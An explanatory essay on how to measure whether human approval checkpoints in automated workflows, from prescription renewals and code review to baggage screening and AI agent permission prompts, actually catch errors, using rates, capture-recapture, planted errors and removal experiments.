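# Which recurring human checkpoints in automated workflows actually catch errors

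## What does a human checkpoint do, and why does its approval rate say so little?

A recurring human checkpoint is a fixed point in a workflow where a person must approve each item, or each item of a certain kind, before it proceeds. Doctors, nurses, software engineers and payments clerks work at such checkpoints, as do, more recently, users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Software increasingly prepares the item, sends it to the right person and carries out what that person approves. The human step usually stays because people expect it to stop mistakes. One can measure whether it does, but not by the share of items the reviewer approves, which is the easiest figure to collect.

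### Three checkpoints

In prescription renewal, for example, a patient on long-term medication asks for more, and a doctor decides whether to approve the request, often without seeing the patient. For *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* (2021), Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues watched five doctors do this at a Finnish health centre and held group discussions with seven others. Requests there arrive electronically, and the doctor has eight days to accept, deny or return each one.

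A careful doctor can find a good deal when reviewing a renewal request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), about a trial in which an AI system renews prescriptions, lists what a full patient record might reveal: blood tests that bear on the dose, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital letter that stopped the drug. The American College of Physicians (ACP), in a letter about the same trial, adds that the request itself can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. But doctors may check none of this when they are hurried, and the Finnish doctors said that renewing became more of a technical task when they had many requests and little time.

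Software teams have a similar checkpoint. When an engineer wants to change a system that customers are using, somebody else must approve the change before it goes live. DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and release software, describes two common arrangements. In peer review, a colleague on the team reads the change. In the other arrangement, the change goes to a senior manager or to a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team. The reviewer looks for errors such as bugs, security holes or clashes with another team's work.

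Another kind of checkpoint is the second signature. One nurse prepares a dose of a high-risk drug, and another checks it and signs before the patient receives it. Finance offices do something similar with large payments. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote in a draft of its *Federal Internal Control Standards* that managers may require approval from several levels for one-off or recurring transactions that carry more risk. In these cases, a competent person has already done the work and presumably looked it over, which greatly affects what the second person can add.

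### Before the act, after it, and what for

In all three examples the approval comes before the act. The final version of those rules, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), emphasizes such controls, which it calls preventive. A detective control finds and corrects a bad result after it has happened, and GAO notes that its worth depends on how promptly the correction comes. A team can often withdraw a faulty software change within minutes, and for acts that people can undo quickly, review afterward may work nearly as well as a checkpoint. It may help very little when they cannot undo the act, as when a patient has swallowed a tablet. Approval before the act also delays every sound item along with the bad ones.

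Catching errors is only one of the jobs people give to a checkpoint. *Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine reasons a lawmaker might want a person inside an automated decision. They include correcting the machine, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons to the people affected, taking the blame, slowing things down and preserving somebody's job. The paper argues that policymakers seldom state which of these they want, and that nobody can judge how well the human performs without knowing the intended role. Change approval in software also serves several purposes. According to DORA, its goals include lowering risk and separation of duties, which means that no one person controls a change from end to end. DORA also sees a use for advisory boards in notifying teams and coordinating their work.

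Some of these jobs distort a count of the errors a checkpoint catches. If engineers take more care because they know a colleague will read their code, fewer errors reach the colleague, and a checkpoint that deters mistakes very well will have hardly any left to catch. Still, most people who defend an approval step have error-catching in mind, and the arithmetic below is about that job.

### Four outcomes

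An item either contains an error or is sound, and the reviewer either stops it or lets it through. That gives four outcomes:

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Item contains an error | Error caught | Error missed |
| Item is sound | Sound item rejected | Sound item passed |

Two rates describe a reviewer's accuracy. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of faulty items that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of error-free items that the reviewer stops. Both are needed because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

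Some reviewers come close to doing that. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models did the reviewing, gives the example of a reviewer that caught 99% of faulty recommendations but also rejected 58% of correct ones. Given 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty, such a reviewer would reject nearly all of the 50 and about 550 of the 950 sound ones, so more than nine in ten of its rejections would be mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers testing people who work with AI, warns that a test that scores only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". It proposes including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and penalizing candidates who change them.

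Signal detection theory, a body of statistics about telling signals from noise, distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell bad items from good and how readily the reviewer rejects when in doubt. The catch rate mixes the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI. The usual measure of how well a reviewer tells items apart is *d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* turns a rate into a distance on the normal curve. For the reviewer with rates of 99% and 58%, *d′* is about 2.1. A second reviewer with the same *d′* but no leaning towards rejection would catch about 86% of errors and reject about 14% of sound items. Of the 1,000 items above, the first would approve about 400 and the second about 820, even though they tell bad items from good equally well, because the first needs less doubt to reject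 an item.

Which of them is better depends on how much harm the mistakes do. A false rejection sometimes only makes a developer wait an hour, but in medicine it can harm a patient. The doctors whom Oravainen and colleagues studied had to weigh the risk of renewing a drug without proper monitoring against the risk of leaving the patient without the drug.

### Why 97% approval can mean almost anything

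Call the share of items that contain an error *p*. Out of *N* items, *pN* contain an error, and the reviewer stops a share *c* of those. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are sound, and the reviewer stops a share *f* of those. Add the two groups and divide by *N*, and the rejection rate is

*r* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The approval rate is whatever remains, 1 − *r*.

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 items and approves 970 of them. That rate is realistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Thirty rejections are compatible with all of the following.

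| What the 30 rejections were | Errors among the 1,000 items | Errors missed | *p* | *c* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error there was | 30 | 0 | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| A few of many errors | 200 | 170 | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| Sound items only | 50 | 50 | 5% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Items picked at random | 100 | 97 | 10% | 3% | 3% |

All four reviewers have the same approval rate. The first catches every error and rejects nothing else. The second lets 170 errors through. The third passes every error and stops 30 good items; I chose 50 errors for that row, but any number up to 970 would give the same approval rate. The fourth rejects about one item in 33 at random, without reading any of them.

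The formula is one equation with three unknowns, so outside knowledge about any of them helps. Suppose there is good reason to think that a share *p* of items is faulty, and the reviewer rejects a share *r*. The reviewer cannot have caught more errors than there were rejections, so the catch rate is at most *r*/*p*, and at least *p* − *r* of all items are faulty but were approved. *Protocol for using mixed methods and process improvement methodologies*, the plan for a study of doctors' receptionists, cites an older estimate that 4.9% of repeat prescriptions contain an error. If requests reached a doctor with errors at that rate and the doctor approved 97%, the catch rate could be no higher than 61%, and at least 19 faulty prescriptions in every 1,000 would go out. A high approval rate is a bad sign only when errors are common, and finding out whether they are requires checking for errors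 in some other way.

Epidemiologists met the same problem with screening tests, where the "reviewer" is a blood test and the "error" a disease. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the frequency of positive results is a bad estimate of how common the disease is, and supplied a correction. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the equation above. In the present notation it reads

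*p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*).

If a reviewer rejects 3% of items, with a catch rate *c* of 60% and a false rejection rate *f* of 1%, then about 3.4% of items contain errors, and about 14 in every 1,000 items are approved despite containing one. The correction requires separate estimates of *c* and *f*, and it fails when the two are equal because the denominator is then zero. This happens when a reviewer rejects at random, so the rejections carry no information about the items.

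The concordance rate, which is how often a reviewer agrees with the system, has the same weakness as the approval rate. When an AI system proposes renewals and a doctor signs them, the two rates are the same. ACP objected to Utah's trial, arguing that agreement between the AI tool and its physician reviewers does not by itself show that the tool is safe.

Even an audit of what came through the checkpoint can mislead. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, and 44% when one did. Although 44% is high, the reviewers may have caught most of the wrong accusations or few of them, depending on how many they received, which the audit figures don't show. If they received 1,000 accusations, 930 of them wrong, and kept all 70 valid ones, they would have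 had to reject about 875 wrong ones, or 94%, to get down to 44%. If only half the accusations they received were wrong, and they again kept every valid one, the same 44% would mean they caught about 21% of the wrong ones.

### A catch is not yet harm prevented

Langer and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces risk. For several reasons, knowing a checkpoint's catch rate is not enough to show that it does this.

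Many errors are harmless, but a catch rate counts them the same as serious ones. When Anthropic graded the actions of its coding agent for severity, it used a scale on which 0 meant something fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 meant irreversible damage to a whole company. A reviewer could stop twenty errors near the bottom of such a scale, miss the one that mattered near the top, and still have a catch rate of 95%. Weighting errors by severity would fix this in principle, but someone would have to decide how much worse one error is than another.

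A reviewer may also notice an error and see it go through anyway, because the correction fails or somebody overrules the objection. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of mistakes in the main US food-assistance programme, gives detection and correction separate probabilities. The AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among those flags, so only 64% of detectable errors are corrected. If either rate drops to 60%, the share falls to 48%. With AI-only review, 17 jurisdictions met the payment-error target whichever rate dropped. An organisation that counts flags as caught errors would notice the fall in detection but miss the fall in correction.

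Even when a reviewer catches an error, a later check might have caught it anyway. The doctor who approves a prescription renewal is seldom the last person to see it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that pharmacists frequently find medication discrepancies as patients move between hospitals, clinics and pharmacies. If the pharmacist would have spotted a wrong dose before the patient took it, the doctor's catch saved a phone call but didn't change what the patient took.

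### Marginal catch

A marginal catch is an error that a checkpoint stopped and that no other check would have stopped before it did harm. Marginal catches are usually far fewer than the catches recorded in the checkpoint's log.

Suppose 1,000 errors must get past a doctor and then a pharmacist. Alone, the doctor would miss 10% of them and the pharmacist 5%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.5% (10% of 5%), so five errors reach patients. The doctor's log lists 900 catches, but without the doctor, the pharmacist would still catch 950. Fifty errors would then reach patients instead of five, so the doctor's marginal catch is 45. The pharmacist's is 95, the difference between the 100 errors the doctor misses and the five both miss.

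The previous case was the favourable one. If the pharmacist's 50 misses all lie among the doctor's 100, then 50 errors reach patients with or without the doctor's check. The doctor still logs 900 catches, but the marginal catch is zero because the pharmacist would have caught all 900.

Real pairs of checks fall somewhere between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write out the general formula for two language models that judge the same claims, and it holds for any two checks. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share of errors that both miss is

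*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The product on the left is what one gets by multiplying; everything after the plus sign is the penalty for shared blind spots. Miss rates of 10% and 5% are the example that Gorbett and colleagues use, and they point out that the joint figure can lie anywhere from 0.5% to 5% if the misses are independent or overlap, a tenfold range with no change in how accurate either check is. A moderate correlation is enough to do damage. At *ρ* = 0.3 about 25 of the 1,000 errors get past both, five times what multiplication predicts, and the doctor's marginal catch drops from 45 to about 25.

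Two reviewers can tend to miss the same errors even if they never talk to each other or share training, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of 1,000 errors are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each of two reviewers, working separately, misses 40% of the rest. Each then misses 200 errors, or 20% overall. Multiplying 20% by 20% suggests that 40 errors will get past both, but the correct number is 80, which is 40% of 40% of the 500 hard errors. The first estimate is too low because the obvious errors bring each reviewer's overall miss rate down to half their miss rate on the hard ones.

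*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) traces this idea to research on software reliability. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. In the theory developed by Eckhardt and Lee, and later by Littlewood and Miller, failures coincide because some inputs are hard for everybody. Adding reviewers helps only a little when they tend to miss the same errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling in which *n* reviewers with correlation *ρ* between their misses are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above two.

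A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on the step before the review. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked pairs of faces that a recognition algorithm had wrongly declared to be the same person. Their detection of these false matches fell by more than half at the algorithm's strictest setting compared with looser settings, probably because only close lookalikes pass a strict setting. A strict setting also lets fewer false matches through, so the combination of algorithm and reviewer may well be safer, but a catch rate measured at a loose setting would badly overstate how well the reviewers do at a strict one.

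A checkpoint's marginal catches, the errors that no other check stops, can be far fewer than its total catches. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command each and ran the same commands past an automatic check. The testers stopped 143 and the automatic check stopped 937. The automatic check had let through only six of the 143 commands that the testers stopped. If the testers' misses had been independent of the automatic check's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the commands it let through.

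## How can one measure whether a checkpoint catches errors?

To calculate a checkpoint's catch rate, one has to know how many errors the reviewer missed, which the checkpoint's own log doesn't show. In airport baggage screening, for example, a screener decides within seconds from an X-ray image whether a bag might contain a prohibited item, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains. Staff search the suspicious bags again, typically by hand and with a test for traces of explosives, so the airport soon learns which alarms were false. Nobody opens the bags that the screener let through. At other checkpoints, too, false rejections tend to be discovered because somebody complains or looks again, while misses stay hidden until they do harm.

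One can find the errors a checkpoint misses by planting errors, having a second person repeat the review, or removing the checkpoint and seeing what happens. Most organisations also have incident reports and records of how long reviewers took, which are easier to use but less reliable.

### Planted errors

Airports routinely plant errors to test baggage screeners. Real bombs and guns are too rare in luggage to show screeners how well they are doing, so software called threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a threat to the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener spots the threat and gives feedback. The share of planted threats that a screener spots, called the hit rate, is a catch rate for planted errors. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall short of a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

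Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the fake threats projected into X-ray images, and they cite earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%. They also had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 of these images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others it was in an implausible place, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto a bag.

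Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. If screeners spotted all 34 unrealistic images in each 100, they would have spotted 54 of the other 66, or 82%. The unrealistic images therefore raise the hit rate by about six points at most, though even a realistic planted image may be easier to spot than a carefully hidden weapon. The scores are more trustworthy for comparing screeners, because those who do better on planted images also do better on a certification test.

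Decades ago, the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed inserting artificial defects into a program before testing, to estimate how many real defects the testing misses, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* by Briand, El Emam and colleagues. Suppose a tester finds 40 of 50 planted defects, along with 24 real ones. If the tester finds real defects at the same 80% rate, the program had 30 of them and six remain. The software researcher John Musa and co-authors objected that planted defects are much easier to find. If the tester finds only 50% of real defects, the program had 48 and 24 remain, four times the first estimate.

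Some of the most informative tests come from radiotherapy, where a faulty treatment plan can send radiation to the wrong place. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) slipped plans with simulated errors into the weekly meetings where doctors review one another's work. The doctors caught 55% of the clinically significant ones. Talcott and colleagues suggest shortening the meetings and routinely planting faulty plans.

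An average like that can hide large differences between kinds of error. For *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (2026), Court, Douglas and colleagues gave five hospital physicists 20 software-generated prostate cancer plans, five of them made from wrong inputs. Some of those five had the wrong dose, and others had the wrong margin, the border around the target that allows for movement. Four physicists caught the wrong dose in the first batch of plans, three caught the one in the second, and none objected to a correct dose. (The paper reports 80% detection overall, slightly more than those counts suggest.) Two physicists didn't comment on margins at all, so they missed every margin error. The other three flagged every wrong margin, but they also flagged 37%, 69% and 87% of the correct ones. Counting only the errors caught would give those three a perfect score on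 margins, so a test with planted errors also needs items without errors.

The tester also has to record what reviewers do rather than what they notice. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, five radiation therapists checked CT scans, some with planted faults, before planning software used them. Four dealt correctly with every fault. The fifth described every fault aloud and understood the danger, but was distracted and approved every scan. At a later approval step in the same test, every physicist failed to catch a scan with missing slices.

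Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how many a reviewer catches. If a reviewer stops 80 of 100, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or about 8 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 72% and 88%. With only 20 planted errors the margin is about 18 points, and cutting it to 4 points takes nearly 400. These figures assume that each planted error provides independent evidence, which may not hold when there are few reviewers. Court's five physicists each saw four wrong margins and together flagged 12 of the 20, which under that assumption gives a rate of 60%, give or take 21 points. But three physicists flagged all four of theirs and two flagged none, so the test is closer to five observations of whether a physicist checks margins at all. Three out of five is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

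Planting errors can also change the behaviour being measured. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and airports plant threats partly to make them more common. If the planted threats are realistic, an airport that plants them permanently can treat the hit rate as a measure of how its screeners normally perform. A team that plants errors for only a month will probably overestimate how alert its reviewers are the rest of the year.

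Reviewers who know what a test is measuring will look for it. One of Court's physicists had never raised a margin problem but began to flag them once the subject came up. Anthropic partly avoided this in its study of dangerous commands by not telling the testers which behaviour it was measuring, though they knew they were taking part in an evaluation.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose routinely planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the output of AI agents. A reviewer who missed some might get a break, a different task or more training. They argue for the idea but do not test it in the paper. In radiotherapy, a physicist may check several plans before meeting a serious problem, so the American Association of Physicists in Medicine has published a report on training with simulated errors, *Simulated Error Training for the Physics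 Plan and Chart Review*, by Johnson, Schubert and colleagues.

Planted errors can also help to estimate marginal catches. Normally the tester withdraws a planted error once the reviewer has decided. The tester could instead send it on to the next check whatever the reviewer decided, while still blocking its consequences. This would show which errors both checks miss and which only the first one stops. A hospital could do this with a doctor and a pharmacist, for example.

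### Blind re-review

Blind re-review tests a checkpoint on real errors instead of artificial, planted ones. A second person reviews the same items without knowing what the first decided. Reviewers' lists of errors are then compared, and the overlap is used to estimate how many errors neither person found.

Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and check what share is marked. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed.

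Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B's 15 errors serve as a test for A, much as planted errors would. A found 10 of the 15, so A's catch rate is about 67%. If A's 20 errors are 67% of the total, the total is about 30. Together they found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so they both missed about five.

In general, if there are *N* errors and the two reviewers catch shares *c*₁ and *c*₂ of them, A should find *n*₁ = *Nc*₁, B should find *n*₂ = *Nc*₂, and, if their catches are independent, both should find *m* = *Nc*₁*c*₂. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

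*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

The estimate is rough when the lists are short. A's 67% is based on 15 errors, so its margin of error is about 24 points either way. If the lists don't overlap, the formula divides by zero. Briand, El Emam and Freimut, in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, tried many pairs of inspectors and could not compute the two-person estimate for 29% of them. A common variant, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, can always be computed. In the example it gives 29.5 instead of 30.

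A more serious problem is that some errors are hard for everybody. In the example of 1,000 errors from the discussion of marginal catch, half are obvious to anyone, and each reviewer misses 40% of the rest. Each reviewer finds 800 errors. Both find 680 of the same ones, made up of the 500 obvious errors and 36% of the 500 hard ones. The formula therefore estimates the total as 800 × 800/680, or about 941. Since the two reviewers found 920 between them, this implies that about 21 errors escaped both, when 80 actually did. Each reviewer's estimated catch rate is 85%, but the true rate is 80%. Errors that neither reviewer could find don't affect the lists. If the first example had ten such errors besides the estimated 30, A would still have found 20 and B 15, but A's true catch rate would be 50%.

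Tests on real documents support this. Briand and colleagues used specifications with known defects that the writers had made by accident or that had turned up later in development. Software professionals at NASA had read these documents separately, and the researchers combined their defect lists to simulate every possible team of a given size. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas they tried was accurate enough, and with three, even the best was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, formulas that allow some defects to be harder to find than others did better, with typical errors of 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. Few checkpoints can spare four reviewers for each item, so a two-person estimate of the missed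 errors is best read as a minimum.

False alarms, by contrast, inflate the estimate when they lengthen A's list without adding to the overlap. If five of A's 20 "errors" were really sound items, A found only 15 true errors, and the estimated total drops from 30 to 22.5. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) compared a capture–recapture estimate with a complete list of how often the files of a huge computer-checked proof use one another's results. About 82% of the matches from a simple text search were genuine, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true total, which equals 1 divided by 0.82.

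The estimate is also too high if the reviewers divide the work, for example if one checks doses and the other checks drug interactions, because their lists then overlap less than chance would predict. If B can see A's decisions, the lists may overlap too much and make the estimate too low, which is why B is kept blind.

Somebody therefore has to decide which of the reported errors are real, and that may be difficult. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions of AI coding agents by risk. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second reviewer who disagrees with the first about such an action has not necessarily found an error that the first missed.

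### Removal experiments

A checkpoint's owner usually wants to know whether removing it would lead to more harm. A removal experiment tests this by comparing the harm that occurs with the checkpoint to the harm that occurs without it, or with a lighter form of it. Researchers have done this with second signatures. Everyone else in the workflow keeps working as usual, so the comparison measures the effect of the checkpoint catching errors that the others would miss. It can also include the effect of people taking more care because they expect a review.

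In the cleanest version, software randomly sends each item either to the reviewer or straight through. On average the two groups contain the same share of faulty items, so a large enough difference in harm must come from the review. If people can tell in advance which items will skip the check, they may prepare those more carefully, which would distort the comparison. Otherwise, they keep preparing every item as though someone will review it, so the comparison doesn't measure whether expecting a review makes them more careful. Measuring that deterrent effect would require assigning whole teams to review or no review for months at a time.

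With staggered introduction, every site makes the change, but at different times and in random order. For example, eight clinics might drop a check one by one, a month apart. In most months some clinics still have the check and others don't, so one can compare the two groups in the same month. Anything that affects all the clinics at once, such as a bad flu season, then affects both groups. Managers may also accept this design more readily than one that denies some clinics the new arrangement.

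A before–after comparison is the easiest method to run, but also the easiest to get wrong. Organisations often add a check after a run of bad luck that would probably have ended anyway. Suppose a hospital unit averages four medication incidents a year, has nine in one year, adds a second signature and has four the next. The signature seems to have prevented more than half the incidents, but the unit has only returned to its average. Staff, software and the mix of cases may also change between the two periods.

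All three designs need many items when harm is rare. For a comparison of two equal groups with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*h*₁(1 − *h*₁) + *h*₂(1 − *h*₂)]/(*h*₁ − *h*₂)²

items, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the rates of harm with and without the check. These are the numbers for a check that halves the harm:

| Harm with the check | Harm without it | Items needed in each group |
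|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | about 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |

In each of the last three rows, about 70 items end in harm during the experiment, about 23 of them because the check was missing. That may be acceptable for formatting mistakes on a web page but plainly not for fatal overdoses, so a hospital would have to count something milder, such as wrong doses that somebody stops at the bedside. Halving the harm is also a large effect, and smaller effects take more items to detect. If dropping the check raised harm from 1 to 1.1 per 1,000, each group would need about 1.6 million items.

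An experiment that assigns whole clinics or teams needs even more items, because items from the same place resemble one another. The survey formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander applied to reviewers also applies here. With 100 items from each clinic and a correlation of just 0.02 between items from the same clinic, the experiment needs about three times as many items as one that assigns them individually.

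### When nothing has gone wrong

Many teams run a less formal removal experiment in which they skip a check for a while, see no harm and decide that it was useless. If they see no harm in *n* independent items, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. It holds because, if harm affects a share *h* of items, the chance of seeing none in *n* items is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *h* is about 3/*n*.

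A team that skipped a check on 500 items and saw no harm can therefore rule out harm rates above about 6 in 1,000. If the harm occurs in one item in 10,000, the team has learned almost nothing, and it would need 30,000 items with no cases to show that the rate is below that level. The rule also applies to perfect test scores. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors might still miss up to about 15% of such errors.

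The rule of three also applies to re-review, with an adjustment for errors the second reviewer misses. Suppose a second reviewer checks 300 approved items and finds no errors. If that reviewer never misses an error, the upper bound on the share of approved items that are faulty is 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. If the reviewer catches only 60% of the errors that got past the first, the bound rises to 3/(300 × 0.6), or about 1.7%. At a checkpoint that approves 10,000 items a month, even the 1% bound allows up to 100 faulty approvals a month.

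### Tracing incidents

The mistake behind a serious incident has usually passed at least one checkpoint. Investigators can trace the harm back to that mistake and list the checks that could have stopped it. They can do the same with near misses, where somebody caught the mistake late. An advantage over the other methods is that the errors are real and the serious ones get the most attention.

Radiotherapy departments measure this systematically. *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy* describes a department that creates over 2,900 treatment plans a year and collects error reports through two systems, one of them anonymous. The study examined where each treatment-planning error was found: at the physicist's check, at the therapist's check or during treatment. Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*,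 combined incident tracing with a search for gaps. Ten physicists reviewed 46 high-risk ways for a plan to fail and noted which ones no step in their process covered, and a committee read reports of 1,599 local incidents.

A catch rate calculated from such records will be too high if some errors were never noticed. Suppose the physicist's check stopped 60 errors, the therapists caught 20 that had got past it, and five were discovered during treatment. The check's catch rate would be 60 of 85 recorded errors, or 71%. If another 40 errors were never noticed, the true rate would be 60 of 125, or 48%.

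Staff also don't report some of the errors they notice. OncLive, a trade publication for cancer specialists, describes a survey in which 49% of senior doctors and 58% of those in training named embarrassment as a barrier to reporting errors in radiotherapy. Many doctors, nurses and therapists were also reluctant to get colleagues in trouble. A department that overcomes this reluctance will record more incidents even if its checks catch no more errors than before. Investigators are biased too, because they already know what went wrong, so a mistake that was one detail among hundreds for the reviewer can look obvious to them.

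Tracing tends to produce long lists of checks that failed, and people may respond by adding more checks. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* cites Ford and colleagues' estimate that the common radiotherapy checks are each less than 50% effective, except for the physicist's chart review at 67%. By the same estimate, reaching 97% takes seven layers of checks. Seven checks that each caught 40% of errors would together catch 97%, but only if their misses were independent.

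### Signs of effort

Approval software can record how long a reviewer had an item open, whether they asked a question, and how often they commented or made a change. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers who spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, and reviewers who stop asking for evidence when the stakes rise. They also warn that this tracking is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data against employees.

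Activity records, such as review time, can prove that a reviewer neglected the work, for example by approving a 40-page document after three seconds. But they are poor evidence that a review worked, because a reviewer can work hard and still look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that did not show. Participants often felt highly confident while missing the hidden defects. An activity log would have recorded plenty of checking, but some participants ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence they had in front of them.

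Reviewers' speed and confidence can change without any change in accuracy, so neither reliably shows whether a checkpoint catches errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The number of comments a reviewer makes can also mislead. The physicist in Court's study who flagged 87% of the correct margins would have looked very thorough, though those margins were fine.

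Signs of effort, such as review time and comments, become even less reliable once reviewers know they are being counted, because reviewers can leave a page open without reading it or add a harmless remark to every tenth item. Researchers also sometimes measure what is convenient. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that much of the empirical work on overseeing AI consists of controlled studies that use proxy measures and mostly artificial tasks. Signs of effort are most useful for deciding which checkpoints to test. If review times at one site suddenly halve, that's a good reason to plant some errors there.

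### Choosing a method

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | How it usually misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Catch rate for known kinds of error; differences between reviewers; with sound items included, the false rejection rate | How common real errors are; catches of kinds nobody thought to plant | Catch rate too high, if planted errors are obvious or frequent or reviewers expect them |
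| Blind re-review | Real errors that the first reviewer missed; a rough total | Errors that neither reviewer can see | Catch rate too high, because both find the same easy errors; false alarms and divided work push it the other way |
| Removal experiment | Harm the checkpoint prevents, given all the other checks | Why it works; effects on very rare harm | A small trial finds no difference and people read that as proof of no effect |
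| Tracing incidents | Which real, serious errors got through, and past which checks | Errors that nobody noticed or reported | Catch rate too high; changes in reporting look like changes in safety |
| Signs of effort | That a reviewer cannot have read an item | That a careful-looking review caught anything | Activity passes for accuracy |

A team with a single checkpoint doesn't need all of these. Suppose it handles 1,000 items a month and approves 97% of them. A minimal plan could look like this:

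1. The team writes down what counts as an error and which errors are serious. Two people classify the same 50 items separately. If they often disagree, the team sharpens the definition before it measures anything.
2. Each month a second reviewer gets all 30 or so rejected items and 100 approved ones picked at random, mixed together and without the first reviewer's decisions. A third person settles the disagreements.
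3. The team plants about ten errors a month, copied from real past mistakes, and makes sure that they cannot take effect. Reviewers know that this happens but not when. After ten months the catch rate has a margin of about 8 points.
4. Planted errors go on to the next check whatever the reviewer decides, so that the team learns which ones only this checkpoint stops.

After three months, the team might have 90 rejections, 60 of them justified, and six errors among the 300 approved items it re-reviewed. That 2% error rate implies about 58 missed errors among all 2,910 approved items. The catch rate is then 60 out of 118, or 51%, and the false rejection rate is about 1%. The catch rate estimate is imprecise because six errors in a sample of 300 are compatible with a true error rate between 0.7% and 4.3%, and so with a catch rate from 32% to 74%. It also tends to be too high, since the second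 reviewer will have missed some errors too.

If the same reviewers caught 85% of the planted errors, those errors are probably too easy to spot. The team should then use re-review to estimate the catch rate and planted errors to track how it changes over time. If the next check would catch nearly all the errors this one catches, and mistakes are easy to undo, the team can reasonably let a random half of its items skip the checkpoint and compare the results.

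## Does a doctor's approval of prescription renewals catch errors?

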